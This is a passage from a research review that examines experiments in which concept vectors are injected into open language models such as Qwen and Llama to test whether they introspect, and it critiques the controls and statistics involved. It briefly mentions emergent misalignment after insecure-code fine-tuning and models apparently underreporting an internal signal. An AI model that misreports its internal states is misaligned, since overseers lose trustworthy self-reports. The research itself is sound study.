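So neither simple bias explains the result with the introspection document. The confusing questions are more of a problem for the other prompts, because with several of those prompts the answers to the confusing questions shifted more than the answer to the injection question. Something in the model's earlier activations easily shifts an uncertain answer about whether snakes have eyelids, and the same may be true of an uncertain answer about whether the model has detected a thought. There are only four confusing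 questions, and one is about the model itself, asking whether it remembers previous conversations. A longer list of questions with the same starting probability as the injection question would be a much better test.

Another control replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same length at each layer. Over 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten seeds, the noise raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. The one notable exception was the vague question with the poetic document, where noise raised it by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1. This rules out the idea that any disturbance of that size produces a "yes", but it doesn't show that the model recognises a concept as injected, because random directions probably have little effect on anything the model does. A harder test would use a vector that clearly changes the model's behaviour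 without representing a concept.

The controls overturned one of Vogel's results. The original post reported that Qwen could also detect emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after a model is fine-tuned on insecure code. Vogel either injected a vector for this behaviour or had the fine-tuned model process the first turn before switching back to the original model. Both methods raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 5% or 6%, while answers to questions with a clear "no" hardly changed. In the paper's larger experiment, answers to the injection question shifted by an average of only 2.0 points with the vector and 0.8 with the model switch, compared with 16.6 and 11.9 points for questions with no clear answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues no longer interpret this as detection.

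### Recovering the concept, measured in bits

Qwen could not name the injected concept unaided. Vogel wrote the start of Qwen's answer, up to where the concept should come, and the probability of "cat" never rose much above 0.5% at any layer. The words that became more likely were mostly ones like "inject" and "thought". The paper therefore gives the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, plus the option "no injection", and asks for a number. The order of the list changes from trial to trial.

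Pearson-Vogel and colleagues score the answers by mutual information, which measures how much the model's answer reduces uncertainty about which concept was injected:

I = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

Here x is the injected concept, y is the concept the model chose, and the sum covers every combination of the two. If the answers were independent of the injected concept, the result would be 0 bits. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so identifying one of nine concepts perfectly takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

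The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, which is like narrowing nine candidates down to about three. The plain question gave 1.05 bits with the introspection document and 0.61 without it. No prompt gave less than 0.52 bits.

Mutual information differs from accuracy because consistent mistakes also raise it. Suppose a model answered "programming" whenever programming was injected and "truth" for the other eight concepts. It would be wrong about seven of the nine, but the mutual information would still be 0.50 bits. The lowest scores could therefore come from a model that reliably distinguishes just one concept from the rest.

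With the 1.05-bit prompt, recovery was uneven across concepts. The model correctly identified programming 99.7% of the time and truth 95.6% of the time, but these two concepts also made up three quarters of all its answers. It identified love only 38.9% of the time, though it chose love eight times as often when love was injected as it did on average. It identified bread and cats less than 1% of the time, and it chose death less often when death was injected than it did on average. The right answer's average probability over the nine concepts was 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

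Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read these figures from layer 62 with the logit lens, because the signal was strongest there, and they removed the "no injection" option and rescaled the rest. The figures are therefore also not quite the model's own answers. In a LessWrong summary, the same researchers add that they chose the concepts partly because the model detected them well. They chose them before the list experiment, so this may have inflated the detection rates more than the figures in bits. The peak of 1.66 bits depends on picking a good prompt, but the minimum of 0.52 does not.

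Even with those reservations, this is the best evidence in the paper. A yes-bias or random noise would not make the answer depend on which concept was injected. A leftover tendency to say "programming" would not by itself produce the digit next to that word on a shuffled list. The result also goes beyond Sridharan's mismatch test, in which the injected concept made no detectable difference to a "yes" or "no". A choice among nine options can reveal faint information that a yes-or-no question would miss.

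But the model can choose the right number without noticing an injection. If the first turn had openly discussed programming, "programming" would probably stand out on the list too, and an injected concept could stand out in the same way. A test would be to give the model the same list after an injection but ask which topic it would most like to discuss. If its answers carried just as many bits about the injected concept, the list experiment would show that the concept persists in the stored activations, but not that the model is reporting on them.

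Earlier versions of the paper argued that detecting an injection and picking its concept rely on the same underlying ability, because prompts that improved one tended to improve the other (correlation 0.68 across 16 prompts, p = 0.004). That p-value treats the prompts as independent, although many share a question or a document. The latest version instead compares the correlation with those from every possible reordering of the four questions and six documents. It finds no significant correlation in either larger model (0.23 in Llama and 0.19 in Qwen-72B) and says that the results do not establish a shared mechanism.

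### A signal that fades before the answer

The logit lens also shows at which layers "yes" becomes likely. The experimenters inject at layers 21 to 42, but the probability of "yes" starts to rise only at about layer 48. The gap between trials with and without an injection is widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability comes close to 100% for some prompts after an injection. The gap then shrinks sharply in the last two or three layers. Both larger models show a similar decline.

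Qwen may contain a signal of the injection that its answers do not report. vgel and colleagues suggest that Lindsey's 20% may likewise be a lower bound on the signal inside Claude. They offer three possible causes of this underreporting: post-training that discourages claims of self-awareness, ideas about AI assistants learned in pretraining, or a cautious default of answering "no" to unfamiliar questions. Their experiments do not distinguish between these.

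Vogel's original plots are a reason for caution, because the last two layers lowered "yes" in every condition, including the one without an injection, where "no" is the correct answer. "Yes" also rose late without an injection, though less than with one, so some of the "yes" in the middle layers is a false alarm, and the last layers reduce true and false alarms alike. Information about which concept was injected fades at the same depth, even though the model expresses it as a digit and has nothing to deny. Part of the decline might come from the method, since the logit lens treats every layer as if it were the last, and Vogel warns that it can mislead. Work on Gemma 3 27B provides stronger evidence for suppression by tracing the components that lower "yes".

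### Does "what seems salient" require introspection?

The best-scoring question for Qwen-32B was "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" In the paper's first version, it scored between 68% and 84% whichever document came with it. It also needs the least introspection. Someone who has just read a page about bread can truthfully say that bread is on their mind without suspecting that anyone has interfered with their brain. If the injection leaves the model's stored activations similar to those left by reading about the concept, "yes" is a correct answer to this vague question, and the model can reach it the same way it would for ordinary text.

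The success of filler fits this explanation. Meaningless Latin gives the model hardly any other concepts that could seem salient, so an injected concept has less competition than it would in a document about introspection or gardening. That is a guess, though, and filler might also help by giving the vector more tokens to act on.

Godet's sentence test gave a similar result. In the comments on *Introspection via localization*, the post introducing the test, a reader reported trying other questions on Qwen2.5-14B and further models. Asking which sentence was "abstract" identified the injected sentence at least as well as asking about the injected thought. Godet's vectors came from pairs such as dog and animal, and may have made a sentence seem more general. Godet took the result as support for introspection, since the model could perceive the injected thought as more abstract or as standing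 out. But the "abstract" question is about a sentence's meaning and does not ask the model to examine itself. When Godet asked which sentence the model preferred, accuracy was at chance, so the model does not choose the injected sentence regardless of the question.

A direct check on the vague question would put the concept in the first message as text, without injecting anything, and see whether "yes" rises by as much. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used a similar control for location. It replaced words in a list with the names of its concepts and asked models which position had been altered, and they rarely picked the right one. So a model asked about alterations does not necessarily mistake a concept in the text for an injected one. The vague question can't distinguish the two, because a model that has just read about a concept has a good reason to say "yes".

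Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer two explanations of why vagueness helps, and say they cannot decide between them. An accurate description of injection may trigger a trained denial, which the vague question avoids. Or the model may have better access to what is prominent in its current state than to what somebody did to its activations. If the second explanation is right, the high scores show that the model can report on its state but provide little evidence about whether it can detect tampering.

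In the latest version of their paper, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues deliberately define "introspection" narrowly, as a report about an internal state that depends causally on that state and that nobody could make from the text alone. Even a "yes" to the vague question counts under this definition. They offer "concept-specific intervention reporting" as another name for the same thing. They accept that a content-free anomaly signal could explain the shift towards "yes", and that such a signal together with a lingering trace of the concept could explain all of their main results. They also say that none of these results requires the model to represent its own state as such. They did not test whether the model can tell a change to its activations from a change to its input, and they add that a model that failed such a test might still have access to its states and merely be confused about where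 the change came from.

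## Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B: noticing an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald think they have found the content-free anomaly signal that might explain the results on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in two far larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B. On their account, the model detects that something unusual has happened but not what it was, and it names the right concept only because the injected vector pushes it to say the word. They call this detection content-agnostic.

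Their study appears to be the largest replication of Lindsey's test. It builds on code that Neev Parikh released in November 2025 for running Anthropic's experiments on open models, and uses Parikh's injection strengths for Qwen.

### Nearly 88,000 injections

Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open-weight models in their families. They added 771 common nouns, from "ability" to "youth", to Lindsey's 50 random words. They injected each of the 821 concepts once at every combination of layer and strength, which makes 15 × 5 × 821 = 61,575 trials for Qwen and 8 × 4 × 821 = 26,272 for Llama. The vector stayed active while the model answered, and Claude 3 Haiku graded the answers. The rates below are averages over the injection strengths.

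| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Detection, worst layer | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Detection with correct concept, best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Both models claim to detect something far more often than they correctly name the injected concept. Detection peaks in the first third of each network, whereas Opus 4.1 did best about two thirds of the way through.

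These rates leave out incoherent answers. At a typical setting, 700 to 800 of the 821 answers were coherent. Counting the rest as failures, as Lindsey does, would lower Qwen's peak detection rate from 53.9% to between 46% and 53%. Its peak rate of correct identification, 13.9%, would probably fall by a larger proportion, because that peak is at layer 70 and Qwen's coherence drops sharply between layers 65 and 75. If half the answers at layer 70 were incoherent, the rate would fall to about 7%.

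Llama's figures depend on a second filter. Lederman and Mahowald tested Llama at nine strengths but kept only those at which at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and detection reached 25% at the best layer. That removed strength 11, where too few answers were coherent, and strengths 3 to 6, where detection was too rare. Selecting strengths for frequent detection raises the average detection rate, so the 31.7% figure describes Llama under favourable conditions. Each layer's average is based on about 3,300 trials before incoherent answers were removed, so random error is not the problem.

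There were far fewer control trials. Zero false positives in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 10%, and zero in 50 with a rate of up to about 6%. False positives at these rates could not explain the detection rates at layer 30, but they could explain the rates of around 4% at the worst layers, so those are not evidence that the model noticed an injection.

### A failed replication on the same Llama model

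*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 controls. Its author injected two vectors, for love and for capital letters, at layer 84 of 126. At low strengths, the answers were coherent but did not mention the concept. At high strengths, they mentioned it but were nonsense, with the word "caps" repeated dozens of times.

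The author tentatively concludes that introspection as Lindsey measures it depends on Anthropic's own post-training. But the two studies of Llama hardly conflict. Each of the 400 trials counted as a success only if Llama reported detecting an injection and named the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that only 0.7% of Llama's coherent answers did both at layer 80. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes even if every answer were coherent. The author also tried layers 70, 90 and 100, but none near layer 30, where Llama did best. The author lists other weaknesses, including the use of only two concepts and of a compressed, lower-precision copy of the model.

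So this null result is weak evidence about whether Llama can detect injections. If the 12.9% figure at layer 30 is right, at least one large model besides Claude sometimes detects an injection and names the injected concept.

### Three wrong guesses in four are "apple"

Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Dog" came second with 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models could detect the injected concept imperfectly, their wrong guesses should vary with that concept. Repeating one answer this often looks more like a default guess that a model gives when it has no information about the concept.

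For Qwen, "apple" is a default in some contexts. When asked to "Name a word" without an injection, it assigns "apple" a probability of 97%. Sonnet 4.5 has a similar default, "elephant". Llama assigns "apple" a probability of only 0.01%, so its preference for apples after an injection remains unexplained. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more pleasant than the injected concepts and more concrete, averaging 4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale of human ratings. Llama's wrong guesses showed the same tendencies.

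Lederman and Mahowald go further and say that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the injected concept. Their grading partly guarantees this, because they told the grader to be very lenient, accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "cold" for snow, and mark a guess wrong only if it was clearly unrelated. Near misses, which would be the best evidence that the model has partial access to the content, therefore count as correct. There can't be very many of them, because correct answers don't exceed 13.9% at any layer even with near misses included. Still, a better analysis would compare all the guesses for different injected concepts without first sorting them into right and wrong.

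### Giving the model the word beforehand

Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the injected concept, for example "Bread." If noticing an injection and naming it were a single process, this hint should improve both about equally.

In Qwen, the hint raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35) but detection by at most 11.4 points (from 22.7% to 34.1% at layer 75). An answer counts as a correct identification only if it also claims detection, so extra claims can account for at most 11.4 of the 17.7 points. The rest must come from Qwen naming the concept in a larger share of the answers that claim detection.

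The evidence from Llama is weaker. At layer 40, detection rose by 7.8 points and identification by 9.3, so nearly the whole gain in identification could come from new claims of detection. Qwen's detection rates without the hint lie between 19.0% and 36.6% at layers 20 to 80 in this comparison, but the main experiment gives 53.9% at layer 30 and 3.6% at layer 80. The paper does not explain the difference.

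The hint is also very direct, since it contains the answer. The experiment shows that a model can get the word from somewhere other than whatever makes it say "yes", but not that it always does.

In control trials without injection, neither model ever claimed to detect a thought when its own reply was an unexplained "Bread." In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald showed the models the same exchange, also without injection, as a transcript of a conversation with another model. Qwen then suspected an injected thought 58% of the time, and Llama 29%. The models can evidently infer tampering from a stray word, but they do not make this inference about themselves. Their claims of detection in the main experiment are therefore unlikely to come from noticing something odd in their own text.

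### Where the right word comes from

When the injection stops at the end of the prompt, Qwen mentions the concept less often, with the largest drop for injections at middle and late layers, but it claims to detect an injection about as often. If Qwen had registered the concept along with the injection, it should still have been able to name the concept after the injection stopped.

The timing of the guesses also suggests that the active vector supplies the word. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test on Qwen at layers 20 to 35, with the vector active throughout, and counted the words before each guess. "Apple" and other wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct guesses came after about 15 words at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35. They infer that Qwen starts with its default guess and that the vector takes time to push it towards the right word. The delay alone could also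 mean that Qwen gradually works out what the thought is about, but then its guesses would presumably depend less on the vector staying active.

The earlier version of the paper also argues from consistency, but this adds little. When the researchers repeated the trials, only 9 of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength produced the correct concept every time, and the paper argues that real access to the content should be more reliable than that. However, consistency is bound to be rare when the success rate is this low. If every answer had a 10% chance of being right, fewer than one of the 6,568 combinations would be expected to produce four correct answers in a row. Finding nine if anything suggests that Qwen names a few concepts quite dependably.

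Together, these results are good evidence that Qwen can detect an injection without identifying its content, and weaker evidence that Llama can. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reaches a similar conclusion about Gemma 3 27B by tracing largely separate mechanisms for detection and identification. Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, which they read as saying that people can sense something unusual in their own thinking and then make up a plausible story about what it is.

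All of this assumes that the "yes" reflects detection in the first place.

### Thoughts in other models, hands and a cow

To look for a bias caused by the injection itself, Lederman and Mahowald injected vectors while asking the models other questions.

They began with 20 plain yes-or-no questions and the ten concepts that each model had detected most often. With these concepts injected, fewer than 1% of the answers to most questions were "yes". Among questions that a model had answered "no" without an injection, the highest rate was 22.7%, when Qwen was asked whether it has a special interest in fruits. This may be related to the apples mentioned earlier. Without an injection, Qwen had wrongly said "yes" to two questions, including one about whether it could remember previous conversations. With an injection, it said "yes" to these only about half the time. Injection also lowered the logit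 for "yes" relative to "no", so a general bias toward "yes" looks unlikely in these models.

The percentages pool all layers and strengths, which could hide a bias at one layer. For example, on 1.5% of trials Qwen said that it gets tired. In principle, that could mean 22% of trials at one of the 15 layers and none at the others.

The results are very different when the questions keep the framing of the experiment. In one control, the model read a transcript in which a researcher tells another model about injected thoughts and asks whether it detects one. The model reading the transcript then had to say whether the researcher had injected a thought into the other model. The vector was injected into the model reading the transcript. The transcript was the same every time and contained no clues, so the injection should not have changed the answer. But at many layers, especially later ones, the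 injected models said "yes" about the other model as often as they did about themselves.

At such a layer, a "yes" on the standard test is no evidence that the model notices its own injection. The injection may make the model more likely to agree that anyone, including itself, has had a thought injected. The same problem affects *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which tested Qwen3-235B at layer 75 and found no false positives with three wordings of the prompt, one of which told the model to be conservative. Layer 75 is in the range where "yes" answers about another model become common, and control trials without an injection cannot reveal a bias that the injection causes.

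For the earlier layers, where Qwen said "yes" about the other model much less often, Lederman and Mahowald tried stranger questions. They told Qwen that on half the trials the researcher would give it the feeling of having hands. After injections at layer 30 and strength 6, it reported that feeling 29% of the time. Another version kept the introduction about injected thoughts but asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen said "yes" in 16.3% of coherent answers after injections at the same layer and strength, and never without an injection.

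The answers about hands may not be pure bias. The prompt has just told Qwen to expect the feeling of hands, so if Qwen detects something unusual, it might mistake it for that feeling. Its report would be false but would still come from detecting a disturbance. This explanation doesn't apply to the answers about the cow, because a disturbance in Qwen's activations is not evidence about a cow, so the 16.3% is the cleaner measure of bias.

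### What survives at the early layers

Around layer 30, Qwen claims to detect injected thoughts more often than it answers yes to any of these other questions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that Qwen does detect injections there, beyond the effect of the bias. They suggest Qwen rejects the other claims more often because those claims are less plausible, since a researcher can inject a thought into a model but cannot give it hands.

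Plausibility could also explain the whole pattern without any detection. Suppose that injection raises "yes" by 5 logits on every question framed in this way, and that without an injection Qwen is already slightly more likely to answer "yes" about injected thoughts than about hands or the cow. The last column shows how often it would have to answer "yes" without an injection for this explanation to work.

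| Question to Qwen | "Yes" with injection at layer 30 | "Yes" without injection, if the push is 5 logits |
|---|---|---|
| Does it detect an injected thought? | 53.9% | 0.8% |
| Does it feel as though it has hands? | 29% | 0.3% |
| Is Trump injecting thoughts into a cow? | 16.3% | 0.1% |

The 53.9% is an average over all five strengths, while the other two figures are for strength 6. Differences this small between the starting points would not show up in the control trials. If Qwen's true false positive rate were 0.8%, it would have a 79% chance of completing 30 controls with no false positives.

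The 5 logits are hypothetical, and other evidence counts against a uniform push. When Qwen read the transcript in which another model says "Blood." for no reason, injecting "blood" into Qwen made it less suspicious: its "yes" answers fell from 58% to as low as 34% at layer 45, apparently because the word no longer seemed out of place. A uniform push would have raised them, though injection did raise them slightly in Llama. Sridharan's pull towards uncertainty also cannot by itself explain the result at layer 30, since it cannot raise the rate of "yes" above 50%. Comparing the shift in logits on the three questions in the table would be a much better test than comparing the answers.

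Lederman and Mahowald do report logits for trials on which the models coherently denied an injection. The logit lens showed that the middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" more than they did without an injection, and that the late layers then suppressed the difference. The main text and an appendix give incompatible sizes for this effect, so only its direction is usable. It resembles the fading signal that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in smaller models. But the comparison here is with the plain questions, on which injection lowers "yes", so the signal in the middle layers could be the same bias that makes Qwen agree about the cow.

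### Withdrawing "direct access"

The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, that both models have "direct access" to an injection. By this, Lederman and Mahowald meant that the models detect it from their internal states instead of inferring it from the conversation. Their evidence was that, at early layers (25 to 35 in Qwen, 40 to 50 in Llama), the models reported injected thoughts in themselves far more often than in the model in the transcript. One would hope to see this kind of advantage if the models had the privileged access that Song and colleagues, including Lederman and Mahowald, require for introspection.

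They lost confidence in this argument after checking the length of the prompts. The transcript makes the question about another model much longer than the standard question, so they wrote three long prompts that included the same transcript but identified the model in it as Qwen itself. In one, they told Qwen to answer on the basis of its "current internals". At the early layers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection about as rarely with all three prompts as with the question about another model. Much of the gap therefore came from the form of the prompt rather than from whose thoughts the question was about.

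Lederman and Mahowald attribute the drop to prompt length. But the long prompts also show the model a transcript of the question instead of asking it directly, and either change could be responsible. Adding irrelevant text to the standard prompt would test the effect of length alone.

They also wrote a short prompt to ask Qwen, by name, whether it detects an injected thought in another model, introduced as a second participant called Chat. With this prompt, Qwen reported thoughts in the other model much more often than it had with the long transcript, though in many cases still significantly less often than in itself. They say the remaining gap supports direct access. But Chat speaks in a role that Qwen never encountered in training, and the results change so much with the wording that the researchers are less confident than before.

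This correction also weakens the later experiments. For their tests of timing and of stopping the injection early, Lederman and Mahowald chose layers and strengths at which Qwen rarely reported thoughts in another model. They had measured this with the long transcript, which also suppresses Qwen's reports about itself. The short prompt gives much higher rates, so these layers are more biased than they seemed. The case against the late layers is unaffected, because even the long transcript produced many false reports there.

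### Lingering effects and recognition

Lederman and Mahowald also dispute the evidence that smaller models can tell what was injected. In an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine after the vector was removed. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection can make a concept more likely to appear in the answer without the model recognising it as injected. The random networks that Rubin and colleagues tested are an extreme case, because they kept a readable trace of an injection but could not have recognised anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this objection limits what their experiment shows.

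The objection also applies to some extent to detection. Qwen still says "yes" when the injection stops before its answer, so lingering effects are enough to produce that word. Lederman and Mahowald can reply that a bread vector has an obvious tendency to make a model say "bread" but no obvious tendency to make it say "yes". However, the same vectors also make Qwen say "yes" to the question about the cow. Recognition can account for at most the part of the detection rate above that bias. At layer 30, this is about 38 percentage points if the bias is measured with the question about the cow, and 25 if it is measured with the question about hands.

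## The misleading-prompt test: do models detect injection or anything unusual?

Even if bias doesn't explain all of Qwen3-235B's claims of detection, those claims don't show what the model detects. Lindsey's test has only injection trials and control trials, so "somebody altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. A model that could detect only that something was unusual would score as well as one that detected the alteration, however many trials were run.

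Singh and colleagues try to distinguish detecting an injection from detecting anything unusual by adding trials in which something is unusual but the activations are unmodified. Lindsey partly shares their suspicion that models may only be detecting something unusual, since his own minimal explanation is that the model has an anomaly detector.

### An obsession written into the prompt

On the new trials, the prompt pushes the model towards a concept by telling it, for example, that it is obsessed with sushi or that it must find a way to bring up sushi in every response. Singh and colleagues wrote 18 such lines and used them with 32 concepts, including apples, Zurich and vagueness. They call this condition "gaslight". The injection trials use vectors for the same concepts.

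Singh and colleagues use two versions of the question that asks the model what happened. The two-option version mentions only injected thoughts and control trials. The three-option version says that the researcher injects a thought on a third of the trials, manipulates the prompt to make the model talk about a certain word on another third, and does nothing on the rest. The model must begin its answer with the number of its chosen option. They shuffle the order of the options, so a push towards the word "yes" doesn't help the model choose correctly.

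| Trial | A model that detects changes to its activations | A model that detects anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | "Nothing" | "Nothing" |
| Injected "sushi" vector | "Injection" | "Injection" if there are two options, either "injection" or "prompt" if there are three |
| Prompt about a sushi obsession | "Nothing" if there are two options, "prompt" if there are three | The same as for the injected vector |

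### What the four models answered

Singh and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B. For each model they tried a range of layers and strengths and kept the setting where it answered correctly most often. This selection favours the models, so an unlucky choice among those settings can't explain the failures on the three-option question.

| Model | Two options | Three options |
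|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reports many injections and raises few false alarms on control trials, but also calls the obsessive prompt an injection | Near chance, with most answers "injection" |
| Gemma 3 27B | Reports some injections and raises few false alarms on control trials | Mostly "nothing", without separating injections from prompts |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A weaker version of the larger Llama's pattern | Guesses on both injection and prompt trials |
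| Qwen2.5-72B | Almost never reports an injection | Chooses "injection" or "prompt" at most 7.7% of the time, without separating them |

They remark that if detection is evidence of introspection, Llama 3.1 70B is much more introspective than Claude. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Lindsey's 20% counts only trials in which the model also named the concept. Prompt wording probably explains much of Qwen's failure. The same model detected nearly all injections with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' best prompt, and Gemma reproduced Lindsey's pattern with only one of the two wordings that Singh and colleagues tried.

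The two-option result for Llama 3.1 70B is less damaging than the three-option result. The model has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi, and must then say that the researcher either put a thought into its mind or did nothing. Neither option describes what happened, though "nothing" is literally correct because the prompt defines an injection as a pattern added to the network. A person in the same position might well choose "injection" as the closest description. With a third option, the model no longer has this reason to choose "injection".

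### Why failing the three-option question is hard to interpret

A model doesn't need introspection to recognise the prompt trials. The instruction to keep talking about sushi is in the text, and the question mentions manipulated prompts, so a model that understood the question could find the instruction and answer "prompt". Gemma mostly answered "nothing" even on these trials, so it failed a reading task. Its failure on injection trials may have the same cause, in which case we can infer little from it about Gemma's access to its own activations.

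A strong preference for one option also hides whatever the model does register, as it did in Ferrara's experiment. A model that always answers "injection" is right on a third of the trials, which is chance. Suppose the logit for "injection" is 4 higher than the logit for "prompt" on injection trials and 2.5 higher on prompt trials. Ignoring the third option, the model answers "injection" on 98% of injection trials and 92% of prompt trials. These rates are almost the same, so comparing the logit gaps, which differ by 1.5, would have been a better test.

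When Singh and colleagues put the three-option question in the form of a conversation, Llama 3.1 70B attributed injection trials to the prompt about as often as to an injection. This is what one would expect from a model that detects a disturbance but can't identify its source. The result is the experiment's best evidence for general anomaly detection, though it comes from one model and one wording.

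Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, because a model with only an anomaly detector could pass by also reading the prompt. If it detected an anomaly and the prompt contained a strange instruction, it would answer "prompt", and if the text looked normal, it would answer "injection". That inference would be sound, but the model would have worked out the source by elimination without perceiving it. Singh and colleagues agree that success would not be sufficient for introspection and regard it as a minimum requirement.

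The injection layer is another problem. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and its best setting was layer 2. A vector added that early is about as close to a change of wording as an injection can get, so the two should be hardest to tell apart there. The main results on Claude, Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B come from deeper layers.

Singh and colleagues did try later layers, up to layer 79. But for the Llama and Qwen models they scaled every vector to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 8. The residual stream usually grows longer as the layers add to it, so a vector that is large at layer 2 may be a slight nudge at layer 50. The search therefore probably favoured early layers. (Gemma's vectors kept their original lengths, and its best settings were still at layers 2 and 8.)

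Two earlier results are evidence against the idea that models detect anything unusual. An unexplained "Bread." in their own reply never led Lederman and Mahowald's models to report a thought, and the models in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rarely mistook a concept written into a list for an alteration. Neither result contradicts Singh and colleagues, because an odd word is a much smaller disturbance than an announced obsession. But both make it less likely that these models treat strange text and strange activations alike.

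### Knowing a state without knowing its source

A prompt that dwells obsessively on sushi will push the model's activations towards sushi even if the experimenter doesn't edit them directly, because the model computes them from the prompt. If the model then reports an unusual preoccupation, it may be describing its state correctly and be mistaken only about the cause.

People often notice a thought but mistake its cause. Someone with a tune in their head may not know whether a passing car put it there, and may guess wrongly if asked. They are still aware of the tune, so we would not say they had failed to introspect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues likewise do not count it as a failure of introspection when a model confuses a change to its activations with a change to its input.

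Singh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some text would very likely produce activations similar to those an injection produces, so it is unclear whether a model could generally tell the two apart. If a prompt and an injection produce the same activations, a monitor that reads only those activations cannot distinguish them. It may therefore be impossible for any system to distinguish injections from prompts in general. This doesn't excuse the failures in Singh and colleagues' own experiment, where the model could look back at the instruction.

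What remains is a narrower criticism. Lindsey's question asks about an *injected* thought, so a "yes" is partly a claim about the cause.

 

When a model answers "yes" to that question after reading an obsessive prompt, it is wrong about the cause, which was the prompt and not an injection. Its correct answers on injection trials may then be right about the cause only because the experimenter suggested no other cause.

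### Does an anomaly detector introspect?

Singh and colleagues grant that injection tests require privileged access. But they say a test of introspection must also require second-order computation, meaning a process that takes another of the model's computations as input and is distinct from the model's ordinary processing.

A model could detect injections without representing a thought, let alone representing it as a thought. For example, a model might report an injection whenever its residual stream vector is longer than 14. If the vector normally has a length of about 10 and an experimenter adds a perpendicular vector of length 12, the new length is √(10² + 12²) ≈ 15.6, so the model reports an injection. It would get every two-option trial right. Its reports would be accurate and depend on its internal state, and nobody could produce them by reading the conversation, even though the rule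 represents only the vector's length.

Singh and colleagues do not count content-agnostic detection as introspection. They argue that everything a language model does, including judging whether a film review is positive, is a computation on its activations, so reporting one more property of those activations is ordinary processing with an unusual output. Lederman and Mahowald do count it as introspection. Two points support them. Song and colleagues' standard of privileged access has no requirement about content, and if Nisbett and Wilson were right, people often know little more about their own thinking than that something is going on.

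The stricter demand comes from research on people, which provides good evidence that judging one's own performance is a separate process from doing the task. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one is much better at recognising their own errors. Disrupting certain prefrontal brain regions can impair people's confidence judgements without affecting their performance. Singh and colleagues want similar evidence from models, such as an intervention that disrupts the reports but not the behaviour they describe.

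That evidence would be valuable, but it wouldn't exclude the length rule, because deleting the rule would stop the model's reports of injection and leave everything else working. Separate machinery is therefore not enough to make a process second-order, and Singh and colleagues don't say what behaviour or wiring would be enough. Even the "lightweight" account of introspection, which Zakharova criticises for missing what is essential, requires a system to represent its own mental states in a way that lets them guide behaviour. Applying that account would again raise the disputed question of whether an anomaly signal represents a mental state.

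The disagreement matters more for what we can expect of the model elsewhere than for whether the word "introspection" applies. A length rule would not help the model answer questions about its goals or beliefs, so if detection relies on something like this, success on injection tests is no reason to trust the model's other reports about itself.

### Tests that a reader of the text could pass

Singh and colleagues also examined neurofeedback experiments, which have trouble establishing privileged access. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* showed a model sentences with labels derived from its own activations, then tested whether it could predict the labels of new sentences. Some labels came from a probe trained to recognise ethical violations. A model could predict those by judging whether the sentence describes something wrong, such as telling a baby that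 one hates her, without monitoring its activations.

To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels, so it picked out a direction with no connection to ethics. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell nearly to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label. For labels based on the main directions in which the activations varied, simple classifiers given only the model's input representation did about as well as the models. The drop shows only that the models could have done the original task without using their activations, because an arbitrary direction may also just be harder to learn from examples.

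In a study of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), models predicted how strongly they held a fact they had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and how strongly they held a contrary claim in the prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. Injecting a vector for the contrary answer raised the predicted strength of that belief. But a classifier that saw only the names involved predicted the labels as well as the models did or better. In one comparison on Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored 57% and the model 48%. Singh and colleagues object that the injection may have changed the model's computation about Rome without the model observing its own belief.

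### Tying the report to a signal by training

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett give a practical reason to care whether a model's report depends on the state it describes. They point out that a model can learn facts about itself in training, such as that it takes risks, but training can't supply these facts for every situation the model will meet. A report that depends on the state could still be right in a new situation.

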